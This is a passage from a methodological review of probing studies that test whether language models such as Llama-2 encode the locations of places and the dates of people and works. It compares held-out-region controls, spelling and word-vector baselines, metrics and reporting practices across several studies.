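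Misleading items would also work for geography. Barenholtz proposes testing places whose described location differs from what their names suggest. In "Idaho's Moscow", "Moscow" suggests Russia and "Idaho's" suggests the American West. A probe on averaged word vectors would tend to place the town somewhere in between, while a probe on a model that combines the two words correctly could place it in Idaho.

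## How much survives when regions, periods and other confounds are controlled?

With a random split, almost every test item has close neighbours in the training data. If the roughly 32,000 training places in the world dataset were scattered evenly over the land outside Antarctica, the nearest one to a test place would be about 33 km away on average. In a decade with the full 350 people, about 28 training figures died in the same year as any test figure (own calculations). A probe can therefore locate a town from what it shares with nearby training towns, which may not work in a region missing from the training data.

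Ecologists have the same problem with maps of vegetation. *Global patterns of vascular plant alpha diversity* notes that its predictors stay correlated over about 2,320 km, so a randomly chosen test plot is never independent of the training plots. To address this, it divided the world into 84 square blocks of that width and kept each block whole when splitting the data. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, found that large-scale models can do badly on such tests.

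### Leaving out one country or one century

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that excluded one country at a time, then tested each probe on the country left out. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. The table gives the average proximity error, which is the share of other entities' predictions that land closer to the true place or date than the entity's own prediction. Random placement would score 0.5.

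| Dataset | Block left out | Llama-2-7B: block in training / left out | Llama-2-70B: block in training / left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | one country | 0.071 / 0.170 | 0.071 / 0.164 |
| US places | one state | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.121 / 0.188 |
| New York City places | one borough | 0.331 / 0.473 | 0.262 / 0.433 |
| Historical figures | one century | 0.129 / 0.133 | 0.115 / 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | one decade | 0.147 / 0.158 | 0.105 / 0.122 |
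| *New York Times* headlines | one year | 0.258 / 0.264 | 0.182 / 0.200 |

These controls hardly affect the results for dates. For Llama-2-70B, they reduce the advantage over random placement by 1% for historical figures, 22% for places worldwide and 72% for places in New York (own calculation).

But 0.5 is a lenient benchmark, because the middle of a map is closer to most places than a random point is. If places form a round, bell-shaped cloud and the other predictions are spread like the true positions, putting every place from the missing block at the centre gives a proximity error of about 0.28, or about 0.35 for a timeline (own calculations). The probes still do well by this standard on unseen countries, states and periods, but not on New York. Predictions there bunch towards the middle of the city, which raises the benchmark to about 0.36, and the probe's error on an unseen borough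 is higher, at 0.433. This result fits Garg's explanation for New York's high spelling floor, since a probe can't learn where "Bronx" belongs if the Bronx is missing from its training data.

The table also suggests that much of the geographic improvement in larger models helps only in regions where the probe has already seen examples, which Gurnee and Tegmark don't discuss. From the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model, the error on US places falls from 0.144 to 0.121 when the probe's training data includes the state, but only from 0.192 to 0.188 when it doesn't. The error on world places also barely falls for unseen countries. For headlines, the gain from scale is almost as large on unseen years as on familiar ones, so larger models seem to represent dates better even in periods the probe hasn't seen.

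Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the probe's predictions for the countries and states left out of its training data. The predictions were generally in the right direction from the centre of the training data but at the wrong distance. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They gave no average angle or other number to summarise the plots.

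If a probe places a held-out country's towns in the right direction from the middle of the map, that is evidence against separate, unrelated country features. With such features, a probe trained without Portugal would have no weight for Portugal's feature, and Portuguese towns would land near the middle in no particular direction. But features shared by several countries could still explain the result. If Portuguese and Spanish towns share an "Iberian" feature, Portugal will land somewhere on the way to Spain.

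### Leaving out a continent or a fifth of the timeline

Barenholtz removed much larger blocks from the same two datasets. One test left out each of five continents in turn, and the other left out each fifth of the historical figures in turn. Pooled across the omitted continents, Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on random splits. For year of death, R² was 0.19, compared with 0.78 on random splits.

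The errors differ greatly from block to block. With the Americas held out, the median longitude error is 152 degrees. The remaining places average roughly 57 degrees east, so putting every American town at that average would miss by about 145 degrees (own calculation, using approximate centres for the continents). GloVe, Word2Vec and Pythia-2.8B all miss by 142 to 145 degrees. None of the four representations seems to help the probe place the Americas to the west. The median error for Asia's latitude is only 6.5 degrees, but Asia lies at about the same latitude as the average of the other continents.

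The probe's errors are much larger when the held-out period is at either end of the timeline. For Llama-2-7B, the median error is 97 years for people who died between 1600 and 1814 and 108 years for those who died between 1386 and 1599, close to the overall median of 101 years on random splits. For both periods, the training data includes people who died earlier and people who died later. The median error is 337 years for deaths after 1814 and 509 years for deaths before 1151. If most of the wrong estimates for deaths after 1814 are too early, the probe typically dates someone who died in 1918 to about 1581 (own calculation).

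### Why the same model passes one test and fails the other

Both studies tested Llama-2-7B on the same places, so their results disagree because they held out different blocks and used different metrics. Leaving out one of about 270 countries removes well under 1% of the places on average and keeps its neighbours in the training data, while leaving out a continent removes between 7% and 31%. By the ecologists' standard, most countries are far too small to separate test places from training places.

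The metrics widen the difference, because pooled R² charges the full price for a map in the wrong position. When one of K equal blocks is missing, the average of the others lies K/(K − 1) times as far from it as the overall average does. Always guessing the average of the training data then gives

R² = η² × (1 − (K/(K − 1))²),

where η² is the between-group share. For five continents this is about −0.42 for latitude and −0.51 for longitude. A probe that drew every missing continent perfectly, but centred it on the average of the other four, would still get only −0.42 for longitude. Allowing for the continents' unequal sizes lowers both longitude figures by roughly 0.15 (own calculations).

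Llama-2-7B's score of −0.64 for longitude is about what a constant guess would get, and its −0.22 for latitude is somewhat better. On dates, a constant guess would score about −0.45 if 80% of the variance lies between the fifths (own calculation). Llama's 0.19 is much better than that, and even GloVe's −0.11 is a partial success. Barenholtz's summary that no representation generalises well is fair for longitude but too harsh for dates.

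Calculating R² separately for each block would be worse still. Death years between 1600 and 1814 have a standard deviation of only about 62 years. A median error of 97 years corresponds to an R² of about −4.4 within that period, although the same median error over the whole timeline would give 0.90 (own calculation, assuming normally distributed errors). Barenholtz therefore reports median errors for single blocks and R² only for all blocks together.

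The right metric depends on the claim. If the model has one latitude axis and one longitude axis for the whole world, probes should have a low distance error and a high pooled R² on a held-out continent. The longitude results are strong evidence against this. Proximity error on a held-out country tests the weaker claim that places in similar positions have similar vectors, and the probes pass that test. A third claim is that north and south are encoded the same way everywhere, even if the probe can't tell where a new region belongs. The correlation between predicted and true coordinates within each held-out block would test this, because it isn't affected when all the predictions for a block are shifted by the same amount. Neither study reports that correlation, which would be better evidence about a shared coordinate system than either of the published scores.

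A probe can also fail on a continent left out of its training data even when the model has an accurate map of that continent. If the model represents the Americas mostly with features that are inactive elsewhere, a probe trained without American places would not learn to use those features. Its failure would then show only that the model's map consists of local pieces, as in the mesh that Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured.

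*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It assigns random ID numbers to 5,075 real cities, so spelling and word associations can't indicate their locations, and adds 100 invented cities in the Atlantic that are absent from the pretraining data.

The method that scores best on familiar regions may not be the best one for unfamiliar regions. Using descriptions from Airbnb listings, Chu and colleagues found that coordinates written as text worked best for locations in the training data, but a continuous encoding of location worked better in withheld parts of Los Angeles and London. However, they split locations at random when they probed the layers, so their probe scores don't measure generalisation to withheld regions.

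### What is left after country and word associations together

In the removal test, a new probe ordered places within countries better after Barenholtz subtracted country membership from the activations. Barenholtz also subtracted whatever GloVe vectors could predict beyond the country, and Llama-2-7B's within-country correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude. Removing a random part of the activations with the same variance lowered both correlations by only 0.01.

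Most of the order within countries therefore survives both controls, at least against a linear function of averaged word vectors. But for people, the within-century correlation drops from 0.13 to 0.03, so word associations also carry most of the little order that the probe recovers within centuries.

### Frequency and fame

Famous places may be easier to locate because text mentions them more often. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, probed models from a few million parameters up to Llama-2 on the world places. They counted how often each country's name appeared in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, the Pythia models' training text. Errors were smaller in countries with more mentions, but Godey et al. call the correlation "mild", and it was not significant for the smallest model. They give the coefficients only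 in a chart. They did not recompute the probe's score with frequency held constant, so their study does not establish how much of the R² is due to frequency.

They found no correlation between a place's population and its error, but this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. They used Pearson's coefficient, and populations and squared errors both have extreme values that can hide a relation among ordinary towns.

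Their best-known conclusion is that larger models are more geographically biased. They measured inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all countries have the same error and rises as errors become more unequal. It rose with model size, even though accuracy improved on every continent. But the coefficient measures inequality relative to the average error. If the errors of two countries fall from 100 and 200 to 10 and 40, the gap between them shrinks by 70%, yet the Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.30 (own calculation).

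Some of the regional inequality also comes from the probe. A probe with an R² of 0.8 pulls predictions about 20% of the way to the average. This alone would misplace New Zealand, which is about 160 degrees of longitude from the middle of the dataset, by about 32 degrees (own calculation), while Italy, which is near the middle, would hardly move. Oceania, where Godey and colleagues found large errors, would therefore have larger errors than Europe even if the model represented both equally well.

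Later work supports the link with frequency but doesn't measure it for coordinates. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) finds that facts such as a country's capital are easier to read out linearly when the two names appear together more often in the training text. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) asks models to reconstruct routes and finds that accuracy differs by up to 50% between regions such as Africa and North America. This is a raw difference in the models' answers, with no control for frequency.

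Barenholtz roughly controls for fame by scoring places that have a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector separately from those that don't. Llama-2-7B's R² falls from 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude on places with a vector to 0.70 and 0.71 on the 695 without one. GloVe's falls from 0.48 and 0.55 to 0.34 and 0.28. Both models do worse on the less well-covered places, but Llama's lead over GloVe is about 0.4 in both groups, so fame doesn't explain the lead.

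Models could also have memorised particular coordinates. *GPSBench* tested this by adding noise to the coordinates in its questions, and accuracy stayed fairly stable. When asked for coordinates, the models came within 0.1 degrees only 8.3% of the time on average, so they are also unlikely to have memorised whole tables of places.

### Rotated and shuffled worlds

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, controlled for memorisation by changing what direction words referred to. They showed GPT-3 twenty small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a direction, and asked it to label a new grid. In rotated worlds they turned all the directions together, so someone who learns that "north" now means what used to be east can work out where south is. In random worlds they shuffled the labels, which destroys the relations between the directions.

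For compass directions, GPT-3 got 43% right in the original world, 46% in rotated worlds and 18% in random ones. Guessing among the eight directions would get 13%. In a harder version, the examples covered only some directions, such as north and east, and the test asked for others, such as south and west. The scores were then 30%, 29% and 8%. Rotation barely changed the scores, so memorised pairings of words and grids can't explain the results. The scoring was lenient, however, because any part of the correct label counted as correct, including "north" for "northeast".

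These accuracies are for written answers. The rotation control would be useless for a probe, because if the researcher rotates all the target coordinates, ridge regression produces weights rotated in the same way and errors of exactly the same size (own derivation). Shuffling the targets does work for probes, and Liétard and colleagues measured their error reduction against such a control.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, got a much less favourable result when they stated the new directions in the prompt and asked models for the coordinates of three objects in a room. GPT-4 placed all three correctly in 79% of cases with the default axes, but in only 34%, 6% and 22% after rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It also scored 34% when the directions were randomly permuted, so preserving the relations between them, as rotation does, didn't help. GPT-4 could repeat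 the new directions almost perfectly, so it hadn't simply misunderstood them. Step-by-step reasoning raised its default score to 98% but left the rotated scores between 9% and 24%. PaLM-2, by contrast, scored 90% by default and 93% after a rotation of 180 degrees, though only 39% after 270.

The two studies tested different abilities. GPT-3 had to infer the rotated pattern from 20 examples, while GPT-4 had to apply a stated rule that conflicted with a familiar convention. GPT-4's failure shows that it used the directions inflexibly, but it is only weak evidence about whether its activations encode where places are.

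*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) reports low scores on a rotation task for somewhat newer models. In English, GPT-4o passes 1.9% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Flash 8.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0%. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes 31% of the time in Arabic, and on a related check the small SmolLM2-1.7B scores 100% in Arabic and Thai and 0% in English. These differences between languages suggest that the scores depend on more than spatial ability, perhaps on the format of the answers. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026 either.

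### Controlled results

The table lists the main raw scores and what remains of them after controls. Scores on different metrics are not comparable. The remaining score is the headroom share in the spelling and entity-vector rows, and this report's own calculation in the newspaper row. Feuerstein and colleagues' correlation for longitude is a raw score.

| Study | Claim | Raw score | Control | Remaining score | Metric |
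|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2-70B locates world places | 0.071 | country left out | 0.164 | proximity error |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2-70B locates New York places | 0.262 | borough left out | 0.433 | proximity error |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2-70B dates historical figures | 0.115 | century left out | 0.119 | proximity error |
| Barenholtz | Llama-2-7B locates world places | 0.89 / 0.89 | continent left out | −0.22 / −0.64 | R², latitude / longitude |
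| Barenholtz | Llama-2-7B dates historical figures | 0.78 | fifth of the timeline left out | 0.19 | R² |
| Barenholtz | Llama-2-7B orders places within countries | 0.35 / 0.23 | country and GloVe information removed, new probe | 0.46 / 0.39 | within-group correlation, latitude / longitude |
| Barenholtz | Llama-2-7B orders people within centuries | 0.12 | century and GloVe information removed, new probe | 0.03 | within-group correlation |
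| Barenholtz | Llama-2-7B locates well-covered places | 0.89 / 0.90 | places without an entity vector | 0.70 / 0.71 | R², latitude / longitude |
| Garg | Llama-2-7B locates world places | 0.88 | spelling | 0.70 | R², then headroom share |
| Barenholtz | Llama-2-7B dates historical figures | 0.82 | entity vectors | 0.1 or less | R², then headroom share |
| Liétard and colleagues | Word2Vec locates cities | 3,447 km | shuffled coordinates | 0.50 | mean error, then error reduction |
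| Louwerse and Zwaan | *Wall Street Journal* mentions track city size | 0.85 | New York left out | 0.45 | Pearson correlation |
| Patel and Pavlick | GPT-3 names compass directions in new grids | 43% | rotated / shuffled directions | 46% / 18% | accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 places objects by compass direction | 79% | rotated directions | 6% to 34% | accuracy |
| Godey and colleagues | Models of all sizes locate world places | charts only | frequency of country names | none reported | R² |
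| Feuerstein and colleagues | Embeddings order places by longitude across the Pacific | 0.93 / 0.85 | none in this score | raw score only | Pearson / Kendall correlation |

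## What must a study report for its score to be readable?

In March 2026 Barenholtz reported that GloVe and Word2Vec predict the latitude and longitude of cities with an R² of 0.71 to 0.87. In October the R² for these vectors and fastText was 0.50 to 0.59. The March scores came from 100 well-known cities, with 20 held back for testing, while the October scores came from a list of 39,585 places around the world. Such choices of data can change a score more than the choice of model does, so a study needs to report them.

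### The names in the sample

Twenty cities are a very small sample. If R² is treated as a squared correlation, the March score of 0.71 for latitude has a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.88, while a score of 0.50 on some 6,700 places is uncertain by only about 0.02 (own calculations, assuming independent places). If the true score were 0.5, chance could therefore explain the 0.71, but it would be unlikely to explain the 0.87, whose interval starts at about 0.70. The fame of the cities probably matters too.

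In the March version, Barenholtz also reported an R² of 0.47 for mean annual temperature but found no reliable signal for elevation, income per head or population. With 20 test cities, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant (own calculation), so weaker signals would usually go unnoticed. Barenholtz warned at the time that the sample might be too small to detect them.

The sample even affected the explanation of where the map comes from. Barenholtz removed the directions in GloVe's vectors that belong to six groups of words, such as country names and climate terms. For the cities in the March version, removing all six groups lowered the latitude score from 0.71 to 0.27, while removing as many random directions lowered it by only 0.05. Barenholtz concluded that much of the signal depends on this vocabulary. For the world places in the October version, removing country names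 lowered the score of 0.47 by 0.095, and removing any other group lowered it by at most 0.053. Barenholtz then concluded that these words do not account for most of the signal. The two tests differ, since the later one removed one group at a time, but someone who read only the March version would have learned a different explanation of the map. The October version mentions a discarded analysis of 272 cities, so the list of cities seems to have grown before Barenholtz dropped it.

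Coverage, the share of names that have a vector, also affects the scores. GloVe covers 85% of the world places, Word2Vec 88% and fastText 92%, and the published scores leave out the rest. Predicting the average location for the missing places would lower the three scores from 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 to about 0.42, 0.49 and 0.54 (own calculation, assuming the missing places are spread like the others). Scoring every representation on the same covered names makes the comparison fair, but hides that a language model can process every name.

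Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. R² is 0.13 to 0.28 lower on items without a vector for every representation that Barenholtz tested, partly because the dates of the figures without vectors are less spread out. The effect of excluding these items on an overall score depends on how many there are. Excluding the tenth of test places that lack vectors raises Llama-2-7B's R² by only 0.01 to 0.02. More than a third of the test figures lack vectors, and excluding them raises the model's R² for figures from 0.78 to 0.82.

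### Choosing the layer

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a researcher can train 32 probes, and the highest test score among them is partly luck. To avoid this, Barenholtz set aside a fifth of the training names as validation data, trained a probe on each saved layer with the remaining names, and picked the layer with the best validation score. Barenholtz then trained a new probe on that layer with all the training names and scored it once on the test names.

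*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) tested this precaution on 36 combinations of model and dataset, using models of brain recordings, not text. It lowered the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, it also changed whether an inner layer beat the output layer. Some of the test sets are small, and one has only 159 recordings from four people.

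The gain from selecting on test data is much smaller in language models tested on more items. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 models for facts about the letters in words, with 800 examples per task and 12 layers per model. Picking the best layer on the test data would have raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019.

Sample size explains much of this difference. If all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B were equally good and their errors independent, the best-scoring layer's R² would be about two standard errors too high. That is roughly 0.006 for an R² of 0.88 on 6,700 places, but more than 0.2 for an R² of 0.71 on 20 cities (own calculations, treating places as independent). The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers make similar errors.

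*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that choosing settings did not inflate its scores. Its usual scores differ from those of a stricter procedure by +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2 Large. But the usual scores used a fixed setting of eight dimensions, so the comparison shows only that this setting did not inflate the scores. It doesn't test whether picking the best test result would inflate them.

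A study can still publish the scores for every layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does so for 444 programming tasks, but labels those scores as descriptive and chooses the layer separately within the training data of each split. A study can also fix the layer in advance, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for their main table. For world places, Llama-2-7B scores the same 0.88 at their fixed layer and at the layer chosen on validation data. For held-out continents, Barenholtz had to fix the layer because the usual validation data include places from every continent.

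A probe's score also depends on the text around the name and on which token the probe reads. In tests by Acharya and colleagues, a probe for a word's last letter scored 0.31 above a simple baseline when it read the word's last token, but only 0.18 above it when it read the average of all the word's tokens. Replacing "The word" with "In the word" before the tested word changed accuracy by 0.02 to 0.05. Gurnee and Tegmark found that writing names in capitals lowered R², and that adding a full stop to a headline and reading the activation at the full stop raised it. A study should therefore print the exact input and state which token the probe read.

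### Matching the length of the vectors

A probe on GloVe has 300 weights per coordinate and one on Llama-2-7B has 4,096, but reducing Llama's activations to 300 numbers lowers R² by only 0.01 to 0.02. Barenholtz reduced them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and calculated these directions from the training names alone.

The models still differ in other ways after this check. The 300 components come from a network with seven billion parameters, trained on about two trillion tokens, whereas GloVe was trained on six billion words. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the amount of training text also explains why Llama-2 does so much better than the Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens.

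### Resampling countries instead of towns

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw test items at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as in the original test set, and recompute the score. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval. This works if the items are independent, but a probe that misplaces one Peruvian town is likely to misplace others in the same direction.

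The remedy is to draw whole countries, keeping all the places in each one together, or whole centuries for dates. For groups of equal size, the interval becomes wider by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between the squared errors of two items in the same group. The 6,690 test places come from 273 countries, or about 25 per country. With a ρ of 0.2, the interval would be 2.4 times as wide (own calculation).

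For example, the difference in R² between entity vectors and Pythia-2.8B on coordinates is 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.05. If the 5,984 places were independent and the errors normally distributed, the interval would extend only about 0.01 either way (own calculation). The wider interval doesn't support a claim that the two are equally good. Both leave about 0.21 of the variance unexplained, so a true difference of 0.09 would mean over 40% more squared error for the worse one.

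Even this interval does not account for how much the probes would change with a different training set, because Barenholtz kept the fitted probes fixed. For dates, the interval is also rough because the test set contains only 29 centuries.

Garg resampled whole building complexes for New York and whole creators for songs, films and books. The spelling floor for creative works has a wide interval, from 0.05 to 0.28, but Llama-2-7B's headroom share stays between 0.71 and 0.78 across that range. For world places, Garg resampled single names, so the interval of 0.59 to 0.62 is probably too narrow.

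### Two proposals for reporting

Barenholtz proposes that every study score static word embeddings on the same items as the language model, then report the difference in score and the kind of advantage the model has. The model may sort items more finely in the way that word associations already do, or it may have a different sort of structure. Determining which takes further tests, such as leaving out whole groups or using places whose names are misleading about their location. The baseline takes little compute and requires no access to the language model.

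Garg asks researchers to state three things before they look at any probe score: the target, the full input, and the part or description of the input that counts as simple. Garg then asks them to report the floor, the ceiling and the headroom share, which is the fraction of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe closes. If there is no obvious choice of simple inputs, they should report several floors, each allowing everything the previous one allowed and something more.

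Garg's example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. The probes predict what is on each square. The labels are either black, white and empty, or they mark whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. None of the floor baselines computes which discs have flipped.

| Simple inputs | Floor accuracy | Headroom share, black or white | Headroom share, mine or theirs |
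|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Also who last placed a disc there | 0.80–0.81 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

These shares are for nonlinear probes, whose accuracy is 0.89 for black or white and 0.98 for mine or theirs. The black-or-white result would look much stronger in a paper that reported only the easiest floor than in one that reported only the hardest, while the mine-or-theirs result is strong against either. For place names, a similar sequence of floors could start with any state or province in the name, then add word endings and finally all letter fragments.

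The share is unreliable when the headroom is small, as with the entity vectors for dates. Garg found a more extreme case in probes that guess a user's age, gender, education or social status from a conversation. Guesses based on wording alone are 92% to 98% accurate, and the shares range from −1.17 to 0.27 even though the accuracies differ by only a few points. In such cases Garg compares the raw scores instead.

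A study of places should use both proposed baselines because they test different things. Word vectors carry information from billions of words of text, while a spelling readout learns only from the training names. But averaged GloVe vectors score below spelling on world places, so GloVe alone would be too weak a baseline.

### Objections to the proposals

The most obvious weakness of a floor is that someone has to decide which baseline counts as simple. A better readout of the same letters would raise Garg's spelling floor, and replacing GloVe with entity vectors raises Barenholtz's baseline from 0.52 to 0.79 on the same places. A critic can keep asking for a richer baseline until the baseline is itself a language model.

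Stating the floor in advance prevents researchers from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but the floor they state may still be wrong, and the choice can decide the result. Acharya and colleagues tested how much of the signal about a word's last letter remains at the end of a prompt that doesn't ask about it. Some seemed to remain when the floor was always guessing the most common answer, but the remaining share was −0.01 when the floor was based on the word's length and its unordered letters.

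The other objection is that no score here shows that the model uses the information, even if the score has a high floor and a narrow interval. Garg describes the method as a complement to causal tests, and Barenholtz says the baseline cannot address causal or behavioural evidence. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and measure how the model's answers change, as Heinzerling and Inui did for populations and dates. A report should therefore say whether anyone has done this for the direction the probe reads.

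### A report card for Llama-2-7B on world places

Cells with two values show latitude and longitude scores. The published scores come from different sets of places, so small differences between rows, such as 0.88 versus 0.89, may be due only to the places used.

| Measure | Value | Places scored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², layer fixed in advance | 0.88 | all test places, about 7,900 | Gurnee and Tegmark |
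| R², layer chosen on validation data | 0.88 / 0.88 | subset: 6,690 with a GloVe vector | Barenholtz |
| R², activations cut to 300 components | 0.86 / 0.87 | subset: with a GloVe vector | Barenholtz |
| R², places without an entity vector | 0.70 / 0.71 | subset: 695 | Barenholtz |
| Rank correlation | charts only | all test places | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Median error in degrees | 3 / 8 | subset: 32,603 on five continents, with a GloVe vector | Barenholtz |
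| Median distance error | 758 km | subset: 5,984 with an entity vector | Barenholtz |
| Proximity error (chance is 0.5) | 0.071 | all test places, averaged by country | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| R² of the group-mean oracle for countries | 0.96 / 0.97 | subset: 6,690 with a GloVe vector | Barenholtz |
| Within-country correlation | 0.35 / 0.23 | subset: 6,690 with a GloVe vector | Barenholtz |
| Spelling floor, R² | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | all test places | Garg |
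| Headroom share over spelling, ceiling set to 1 | 0.70 | all test places | Garg |
| GloVe baseline, R² | 0.47 / 0.53 | subset: 6,690 with a GloVe vector | Barenholtz |
| Headroom share over entity vectors, ceiling set to 1 | 0.50 | subset: 5,984 with an entity vector | own calculation from Barenholtz |
| Proximity error, country left out | 0.170 | all test places, averaged by country | Gurnee and Tegmark |
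| R², continent left out | −0.22 / −0.64 | subset: 32,603 on five continents, with a GloVe vector | Barenholtz |
| Effect of changing the activations along the probe's direction | none reported; tests on single neurons only | not applicable | Gurnee and Tegmark |
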